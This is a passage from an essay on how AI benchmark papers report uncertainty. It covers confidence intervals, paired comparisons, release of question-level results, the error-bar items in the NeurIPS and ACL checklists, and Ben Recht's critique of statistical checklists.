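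The Terminal-Bench paper measures variation between runs, but Wang objects that this ignores the choice of tasks. Suppose an agent averages 50% on 89 tasks over five runs, and half of the variance in single-attempt results comes from randomness between runs. The standard error of its average is 1.7 percentage points if only that randomness is counted, and 4.1 points if the choice of tasks is counted too. A claim about command-line work in general requires the larger figure.

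Anthropic describes its error bars as coming from "bootstrap sampling within problems", and Arawjo asks whether they are standard errors or confidence intervals, and at what confidence level. The wording also suggests that Anthropic resampled attempts at each problem and kept the problems fixed. If so, the bars leave out the uncertainty from the choice of problems, and doubling their length wouldn't account for it.

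According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard had paused evaluations of new models by April 2026 to work on reliability. Running each combination only once was just part of the problem. On two of its benchmarks, environment errors occurred in roughly 40% of runs, and an agent that did nothing passed 38% of tau-bench's airline tasks as originally built. A confidence interval around such a score would be valid, but the score would measure something other than ability.

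### Standard errors in place of confidence intervals

Arawjo mainly objects that developers who draw error bars usually extend them one standard error to each side. Such bars contain the true value only about 68% of the time, but readers tend to assume they almost always do. In his opening example, GPT-5.5's bar doesn't overlap its competitors' bars until he roughly doubles the bars to show 95% intervals.

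This criticism is right for a single score. A model with 70% accuracy on 500 questions would get a bar from 68% to 72% instead of 66% to 74%, and a reader who didn't know the difference would think the score was twice as precise as it is.

The short bars are less misleading for comparisons than they seem. Bars that extend one standard error either way stop overlapping when the scores are two standard errors apart, or 4.1 points in this example. Models normally answer the same questions, and under Wang's rule of thumb the standard error of their difference is then about the same as that of one score, so a gap of two standard errors is just significant at the 5% level. In the example with 66 disagreements, equally good models would show a gap that large only about 1% of the time. If they had answered separate sets of questions, they would show one about 16% of the time.

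Requiring two models' full 95% intervals not to overlap is too strict a test for a difference between them. Arawjo puts the p-value at about 0.006 when two such intervals just touch, even without pairing. Shorter bars can therefore give a reasonable quick check between two models chosen in advance, provided the bars account for question sampling and not just variation between repeated runs. The check fails if a reader searches a chart of 20 models for any gap.

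Arawjo recommends labelled 95% intervals and suggests drawing them as solid blocks that fade out towards the 99% and 99.9% limits, so that readers don't treat the 95% limit as a sharp cutoff. Naming the kind of variation in the label would help just as much, because readers can't tell from the drawing style whether the questions were held fixed.

### Whether question-level results are public

A missing error bar does little harm if readers can compute it, but paired comparisons and clustered standard errors require question-level results, which developers seldom release in a form others can use. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* states that most results appear as a single accuracy figure in a PDF, a model's documentation or a leaderboard.

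*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a shared format and a public collection for evaluation results. By May 2026, the collection held more than 200,000 average scores for 22,235 models, with question-level results in optional files. The format includes a field for the number of samples behind an uncertainty estimate. Contributors filled it in for 30% of entries on average across the collection's 31 sources and formats. This average weights each source or format equally, however many entries it has, so the share of all scores with this information may differ. Some fields may also be empty because contributors didn't copy the information from the original source.

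Question-level results can reveal errors that no confidence interval would. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM and compared the scores question by question. On one reasoning test, the Pythia model's official answers were all empty and had scored zero, so the usual formula would have given a standard error of zero. In the rerun, the model did answer and scored low, but above zero. On another benchmark, the official run and the rerun had used different questions under the same name.

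Without a record of the settings used, an outsider can't easily tell whether two scores differ because of luck or setup. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 102,000 published results. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one setting needed for a basic rerun was missing, most often the temperature or the maximum length of an answer. Where a developer and an outside evaluator had both tested a model on the same benchmark, the developers' entries included none of these settings and the outside evaluators' entries included 16.6% of them.

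A second measurement is rarely available either, because only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. *Evaluation Cards* applies this threshold to every benchmark and acknowledges that it does not account for sampling variance. With a run-to-run variance of 0.05 per question, two runs of the same evaluation would differ by more than 5 points almost 40% of the time if it had 30 questions, and almost never if it had 500. Some of the 94 disagreements may therefore be due to chance, and identifying which ones would require the number of questions and, ideally, the answers.

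### Whether the missing error bars would have changed a conclusion

An audit of what papers report can't show which of their findings would fail a proper test. *EvalSafetyGap* makes this point about the 16.0% figure, noting that the differences reported in the other papers aren't all noise, but many lack the analysis that a strong claim needs. A lead of 30 points on 500 questions would pass any of the usual tests, whether or not the paper included one.

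*The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) compares typical margins with the variation in results for methods that automatically improve an agent over many rounds. It collected the margins reported in nine papers, measured how much results vary on four benchmarks, and calculated how many times a researcher would have to repeat each method to detect such margins with 80% power.

| Benchmark | Margin of 1.2 points | Margin of 3.4 points | Margin of 6.6 points |
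|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 33 | 5 | 2 |
| OfficeQA | 75 | 10 | 3 |
| ALFWorld | 152 | 19 | 6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 181 | 23 | 6 |

The middle column is the median margin, and the outer two are the quartiles. Each repetition includes the whole process of improving the agent and the final test, so it costs much more than another evaluation run. The figures for Terminal-Bench imply that if a researcher tried two methods once each, and one was truly better by 3.4 points, the worse method would come out ahead about 28% of the time. On SpreadsheetBench, this would happen about 10% of the time. A margin of the usual size, without repetitions, is therefore weak evidence on the noisier benchmarks, though this doesn't prove any of the nine papers wrong.

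Omitting error bars matters most when a decision depends on a threshold. Wilson and colleagues use the example of a common fair-hiring rule, under which a selection process is unfair if it selects any group at less than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group. Suppose a test of screening software with 50 applicants per group selects 20 from one group and 17 from the other. The ratio is 0.85, so the software passes. But the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.51 to 1.42, which is compatible with serious discrimination against either group. With 500 applicants per group and the same selection rates, the interval would be 0.72 to 1.00, which still includes 0.8. Putting the whole interval above 0.8 would take about 3,600 applicants per group.

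## What checklists ask when error bars are missing

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, and the main conferences on language technology require every submission to include a checklist that asks whether the paper has error bars. Authors can answer "no" if they give a reason, and NeurIPS suggests cost as one.

### How one question became a page of guidance

In late 2018, Joelle Pineau proposed a reproducibility checklist to address recurrent gaps in the experimental methods of machine learning papers. According to *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), NeurIPS made the checklist compulsory in 2019, and one item was "clearly defined error bars". Another item is the exact number of training and evaluation runs, so authors who fill in the checklist properly have to disclose when they did only one run.

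Two years later, the conference's program chairs replaced it with a broader checklist that also covered ethics and harm to society. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) wrote that they wanted to place little burden on authors, and that they expected some to answer "no" and this would not be a ground for rejection. That year's template had one question about error bars, and its only example was error bars "with respect to the random seed after running experiments multiple times". On that reading, error bars require repeated runs, so a group that couldn't afford to repeat its experiments had a good reason to answer "no".

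In *Standard error of what now* (2025), the computer scientist Ben Recht traced how the wording changed after that. In 2023, NeurIPS began to accept "other information about the statistical significance" as an alternative to error bars. In 2024, it added a long passage on how to calculate and describe error bars, which remains almost word for word in the 2026 checklist. These changes let researchers answer "yes" without repeating a run, but the old excuse stayed in the instructions.

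### What the 2026 wording accepts

NeurIPS (2026) prints the current checklist in its paper template. For each item, authors answer "yes", "no" or "n/a" and add a justification of one or two sentences, though the conference's web page calls the justification optional. Reviewers see the answers, and accepted papers include them.

The instructions call "no" perfectly acceptable with a proper justification. Their first example of one is that error bars would be "too computationally expensive".

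Item 7 covers statistical significance. Authors should answer "yes" if they report error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests, at least for the experiments behind their main claims. They should also state which sources of variation the error bars capture, how they calculated them and what they assumed. None of this requires a second run. A group that ran 20 models once each can calculate an interval for every score, explain that it covers the choice of questions and the randomness within a single run, and truthfully answer "yes".

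Expense is therefore a valid reason to omit error bars only if they would show just run-to-run variance, because estimating that variance requires running the model again. The extra computation for an ordinary single-run interval or a paired comparison takes seconds on a laptop.

The NeurIPS checklist doesn't make this distinction, and people writing benchmark papers may miss it because of the examples the checklist gives. It lists the split between training and test data, the starting weights, the random drawing of a parameter, and the overall run as sources of variation, which suit researchers who train their own models. The list doesn't include the choice of benchmark questions, but it is only a list of examples, and an interval that accounts for that choice clearly qualifies.

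Some of the technical advice is useful for small benchmarks. Authors may draw bars of one standard error if they label them. They should avoid symmetric error bars that extend beyond the possible range, such as above 100%. If they haven't checked that the errors are normally distributed, they should describe a bar as two standard errors rather than a 96% interval. For right-or-wrong questions, a Wilson interval avoids both problems.

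Three other items also matter for a paper with single runs:

- Item 1 asks whether the claims reflect how far the results are likely to generalise.
- Item 2, on limitations, advises authors to discuss the scope of their claims if they used only a few datasets or "a few runs".
- Item 8 asks for the computing resources behind each run and for an estimate of the total, which lets readers check whether an appeal to cost is plausible.

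However, no item directly asks how many times the authors ran each model, as Pineau's checklist does.

Under the NeurIPS (2026) guidelines for the Evaluations and Datasets track, where many benchmark papers go, reviewers should reward authors for being open about limitations. For a new benchmark, they should also consider whether it allows reliable comparison between methods, which gives them a reason to ask for paired differences. But the mandatory checks for such papers cover anonymity, code and dataset documentation, so a reviewer can complete all of them without noticing that a ranking has no error bars.

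### The rule for language research

ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for Association for Computational Linguistics conferences, has a more suitable rule for single runs. Authors use its checklist to state whether they report descriptive statistics such as error bars. Under the same checklist, readers should always be able to tell whether a result is an average, a maximum or "just a single run".

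The checklist's guidance suggests Clopper–Pearson intervals as one way to get error bars. These need only the number of correct answers and the number of questions, so the price of a second run doesn't justify leaving error bars out. For 350 correct answers out of 500, the interval is 65.8% to 74.0%, almost the same as the Wilson interval. Both methods assume that the questions are independent and scored as right or wrong.

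NAACL's 2021 *Reproducibility Checklist* asked for the exact number of runs and for summary statistics such as error bars, but only for results "involving multiple experiments". Researchers who ran each model once could reasonably have skipped both.

| | NeurIPS 2026 | ACL Rolling Review |
|---|---|---|
| Must the paper identify a single run? | Only indirectly, through limitations and computing resources | Yes |
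| Does the guidance name an interval that needs no second run? | It mentions formulas and the bootstrap in general | Yes, Clopper–Pearson |
| Must the paper name the source of variation? | Yes | Not explicitly |
| Can authors answer "no" with a reason? | Yes, and cost is an example | Yes |

The best features of the two rules would fit in one sentence asking authors for the number of runs and the source of variation behind each error bar.

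ACL Rolling Review can reject a submission without review if its authors systematically fail to give either a relevant section or a justification in the checklist. Since the EMNLP 2025 conference, it has published the completed checklists of accepted papers. It hopes that authors will think more carefully about answers that everyone can read (*EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*, 2025).

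### Answers that cite cost

Published checklists show how authors use the expense excuse. The following examples illustrate different uses, and they don't show how common each one is.

In *Tracing the Cascade*, Feng, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested scientific agents for false statements in their reasoning. They answered "no" to the checklist question on error bars, citing the "prohibitive" cost for 10 models and 1,295 queries. But under item 8 of the checklist, they put the cost of the whole evaluation at about $350. If that covers one run of all ten models, four more runs would have cost about $1,400, and a pilot that ran three models four more times on 100 questions would have cost about $32.

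Feng and colleagues could have computed intervals without running the models again. If their 1,295 right-or-wrong questions were independent, a score near 50% would have a 95% interval of about ±2.7 points. The true interval may be wider, because they generated the questions from a network of scientific concepts and found that errors concentrated on a few central ones. Results on questions about the same concept are probably correlated, so clustered standard errors would be more appropriate.

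*How Mobile World Model Guides GUI Agents?* (2026) has a better reason for omitting error bars, because its experiments include training and it cites the high cost of "repeated training and evaluation". It offers fixed evaluation protocols and consistent test splits as a substitute. Giving every system the same test questions makes a comparison fairer and allows a paired test, but it doesn't show whether a difference is larger than chance would produce.

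*A Matter of TASTE* also cites cost, but for airline tasks it reports how often an agent succeeded in all three attempts (pass^3). Anyone with the result of each attempt could estimate run-to-run variance without paying for more runs.

*Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the most convincing appeal to cost. Four coding agents each tried to improve a published machine learning model on 25 scientific tasks. Each attempt had eight H200 processors for 12 hours, so one attempt by every agent at every task took up to 9,600 processor-hours. At $2.50 an hour, the price implied by the figures for The Well, repeating the full set once more would cost about $24,000, not counting the agents' own model calls.

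Zhong and colleagues answered "no", but they also made four repeat runs on six benchmarks. Because results varied between runs, they decided not to treat the agents' average scores as a leaderboard. That decision was also wise because more than half of Claude Opus's average improvement came from two benchmarks. Opus improved the published results by an average of 10.4% across 20 benchmarks, compared with 4.4% for Codex, but it gained 64.4% and 46.4% on those two and averaged about 5.4% on the other 18.

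Some of their other claims still need caution. They report that at least one agent improved on the published result for every benchmark, but the best of four single attempts is likely to include some good luck, and the smallest gain was only 1.1%. They also claim that additional instructions raised Opus's average from 10.4% to 20.1%, but the two benchmarks with very large gains could heavily affect this comparison of averages.

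### Other reasons, and two good answers

Some papers omit error bars for reasons other than cost. *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about hospital records, ran 22 models once each. For the 15 models it tested at temperature zero, it argues that the outputs are deterministic and that error bars "do not apply". Both claims are wrong because rounding can still change the answers, and a different set of questions would still change the score.

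The paper also calls single runs standard practice, which is probably true but doesn't affect how uncertain the scores are. Its third argument is better: it considers the benchmark's 8,036 questions about the content of the records enough for stable scores. If the questions were independent, a score of 70% would have a 95% interval of only ±1.0 point. But the questions come from 967 conversations, about eight in each, and with a correlation of 0.3 between questions in the same conversation, the interval would be ±1.8 points. Even error bars this narrow are worth printing, because some of the 231 pairs among the 22 models may have scores closer than that.

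*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) answers "no", explaining that its effects are "very large and far outside the error bars". This could well be correct, but readers can't check it because the paper doesn't report the error bars. If they were calculated, the paper could have included them and answered "yes".

A "yes" can be just as uninformative. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) answers "yes" to the questions about error bars and about training and test details, and gives "Not applicable" as the justification for both.

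Two other papers show that a good answer can be short. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of email agents, bases its "yes" on exact McNemar tests and paired bootstrap tests, and reports confidence intervals and p-values for its main results. *FrontierOR* (2026), which tests how well language models design optimisation algorithms, resamples its tasks to get 95% intervals, including for paired differences. It explains in its justification that these "capture variation across tasks for the recorded runs". Readers learn from that phrase both the source of variation and that the intervals come from existing runs.

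### Whether checklists improve papers

Nobody seems to have tested checklists in a way that would show whether they cause authors to report more error bars. The 2019 NeurIPS programme produced useful data, but it had no comparison group of papers without a checklist.

*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* found that papers with a "yes" on many of the checklist items had a higher acceptance rate. Reviewers may have rewarded the reported information. But careful researchers with enough money are more likely both to report error bars and to write papers that are good for other reasons, so the pattern could appear even if no reviewer read the checklist. When the organisers asked reviewers whether the checklist answers had been useful for evaluating a submission, 34% said yes.

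Authors filled in the checklist twice, when they submitted in May 2019 and for the final version in October. Any change between the two could come from the reviewers' comments or from the authors' own revisions. Comparing all the May answers with all the October answers would also mean comparing different sets of papers, since only accepted papers have a final version. The answers also contain mistakes. On one question where the organisers expected every paper to qualify, 3% of authors answered "no" or "not applicable", which the organisers thought might reflect different interpretations.

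In 2024, NeurIPS tested a language model that gave authors feedback on their checklist answers, using 234 volunteered papers. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) reports that over 70% of the surveyed authors found the assistant useful, and over 70% said they would change their paper, their checklist answers or both. Of 52 authors who described problems, 20 said the feedback was inaccurate and 14 said it was too strict.

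The study found signs that the feedback helped some authors improve their submissions, but acknowledges that it can't attribute changes in the papers to the assistant. Volunteers may have been unusually willing to revise. Authors can also improve a justification without changing the paper. For instance, replacing "too expensive" with a detailed account of what 20 large models would cost makes a better checklist answer, but the results table still has no error bars.

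Counting "yes" answers wouldn't settle the matter either, because the count would include answers like the one in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*. A randomized experiment would be more informative. Some authors would get the existing question, and others would get one about the number of runs and the source of variation. People who don't know which version an author received would then check the finished papers.

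### Recht's objection

In July 2025, Recht argued that the checklist's statistical rules don't help anyone. He had seen reviewers dismayed that submissions lacked proper error bars. He found that the checklist had grown to 3,800 words, twice its original length, with three times as many items. He also noted that NeurIPS had called it an experiment but had no control group. He thought the single question from 2021 was reasonable, since it is useful to know whether a method gives stable results. But he saw no reason for readers to care about the exact normal approximation behind an error bar, and he described statistics as "a bunch of arbitrary rules we use for approval". He accepted such rules for approving drugs, but nobody had explained to him whether or why they improve machine learning papers.

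He also argued that small benchmarks don't need error bars. The mathematics competition AIME has 15 problems, and he considers it interesting if a machine solves even one. He wrote that with so few questions, readers should "just look at the answers". He added that the main advances of the past 15 years came from researchers' intuition about what would work, with little help from statistical theory. He found it most revealing that authors must describe their normal approximations but don't have to release their code. He blamed this on the influence of private companies, which submit many of the papers.

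In a follow-up, *Metascience of pull requests*, Recht (2025) proposed that conferences instead have one strong norm of openness in code, data and models. Researchers could then try a method themselves and decide whether to adopt it. He also argued that systematic errors, which push results in one direction, matter more than sampling errors.

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2025) agreed with parts of this in *Steering a middle ground between two extreme takes*. He called the checklist a bureaucratic nightmare, ridiculed its advice about 96% intervals, and disliked the focus on statistical significance. But he replied that a bad checklist doesn't make statistics arbitrary, and that whether a checklist is useful depends on what it contains.

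Jessica Hullman (2025) questioned Recht's view in *Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models*, before his follow-up. In the discussion below her post, she wrote that the main problem is overgeneralisation, where papers test a method in a few settings and then imply that it should replace everything before it. She doesn't think significance tests are the answer and worries that statistics can make results look more rigorous than they are. She objected to error bars that nobody can interpret, but asked what else would bring claims into line with the evidence. She later complained that Recht's follow-up had misrepresented her as a supporter of NeurIPS-style checklists.

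Recht is right that error bars would add nothing to some claims. If a paper says that a model solved a problem no earlier model had solved, a reader needs the solution and a way to check it. He is also right that systematic errors can be larger than sampling errors. Correcting defective tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 raised scores by up to 12 points, while the standard error in the 500-question example is 2.0 points. The studies of checklists also support his complaint that nobody has shown the rules to work.

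His argument fails for rankings. If 20 equally good models each have a 60% chance of solving any given problem in a set of 15, the best will typically solve 12 or 13 and the worst 5 or 6. Someone who reads all 300 answers will see which problems each model solved, but not that the order is due to chance. For that, they need to know how large a gap equally good models would produce, which is a statistical question. The size of that gap isn't a matter of convention, although the usual 5% threshold is. With 500 questions, they would also have 10,000 answers to read.

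Open code doesn't remove the need for error bars either. Repeating the evaluation in the example would cost $20,000, which few readers would pay to check a table. Those who did would get slightly different scores. If a model scored 70% in the paper and 68% in the repetition, they would need the run-to-run variance to tell whether something had gone wrong. If each run has a standard error of 1.0 point, two identical evaluations would differ by 2 points or more about 16% of the time.

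If researchers published the question-level results with the models' answers, readers could inspect the answers, as Recht suggests, look for defective questions, and calculate any interval or run any paired test they wanted. This costs far less than repeating the evaluation, and it works for benchmarks of commercial models, whose weights the researchers can't release.

His complaint about code applies less to some benchmark papers. In its 2026 Evaluations and Datasets track, NeurIPS requires code at submission if the main contribution is a reusable tool, such as an evaluation toolkit or a benchmarking platform. For new benchmarks in general, it strongly encourages authors to release code and asks them to justify leaving it out.

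### A disclosure for the 20-model example

The researchers with 20 models and 500 questions can describe their uncertainty in one table row, a two-sentence checklist answer and a paragraph on limitations. In this example, they also paid $2,400 for the pilot on three models. The row below is for model H, which solved 350 of the 500 questions. Three of the other models were significantly better and ten were significantly worse. The number of unresolved pairs in the limitations paragraph is invented.

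| Model | Runs | Correct answers | Score | 95% interval | Plausible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 1 | 350 of 500 | 70.0% | 65.8% to 73.9% | 4 to 10 |

The answer to item 7 can be "yes":

> Yes. Each model ran once. The 95% Wilson intervals in the results table account for variation from the choice of questions and from chance in that run, assuming the questions are independent. McNemar's tests with Holm's correction compare all 190 pairs of models. The limitations section describes a pilot with repeated attempts.

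The limitations paragraph contains what doesn't fit in the table:

> Each of the 20 models attempted each of the 500 questions once. The intervals concern performance on other questions of the same kind. In a pilot, a weak, an average and a strong model made four more attempts at each of 100 randomly chosen questions. The other 17 models made no repeated attempts. The pilot implies that the average model, H, would have a run-to-run standard error of about 1.0 point on the full benchmark (95% interval 0.8 to 1.2). Every model used the same harness and prompt, with one effort setting and one provider per model. The intervals don't include the effects of changing any of these, or of a fault that affected a whole run. After correction, the order of 60 of the 190 pairs remains unresolved, including every pair among the five highest-scoring models, so these results don't identify a single best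 model.

Under item 8, the researchers would report $20,000 for the main runs and $2,400 for the pilot. They would also publish the question-level results, so readers interested in two particular models could test that pair without correcting for the other 189 comparisons.

A group that couldn't afford the pilot would replace that part with a statement that it ran no model twice and that the run-to-run variance is unknown. It could add that, if the shares of variance matched those Zhou and colleagues measured on programming problems, a score of 70% would have a run-to-run standard error of 0.5 to 1.3 points. The answer to item 7 would still be "yes".

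A weak version of the same disclosure might give only the score and the rank:

| Model | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| H | 70.0% | 6 |

> No. Error bars would require running 20 large models repeatedly, which would take too much compute. All models answered the same questions at temperature zero to ensure a fair comparison.

Its limitations section might add that "results may vary slightly between runs".

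A reviewer who follows the NeurIPS instructions would have little reason to object to the answer, because it uses the conference's own example. The answer is also partly true, since four more runs of every model would cost $80,000. But nobody has measured whether the variation is slight, and a temperature of zero doesn't remove it. The rank of 6 looks exact, although the data are compatible with any rank from 4th to 10th. Readers who know the number of questions can calculate the interval for each score but can't do the paired tests. Apart from the pilot, the stronger version uses only the 10,000 answers already collected for the weak version.
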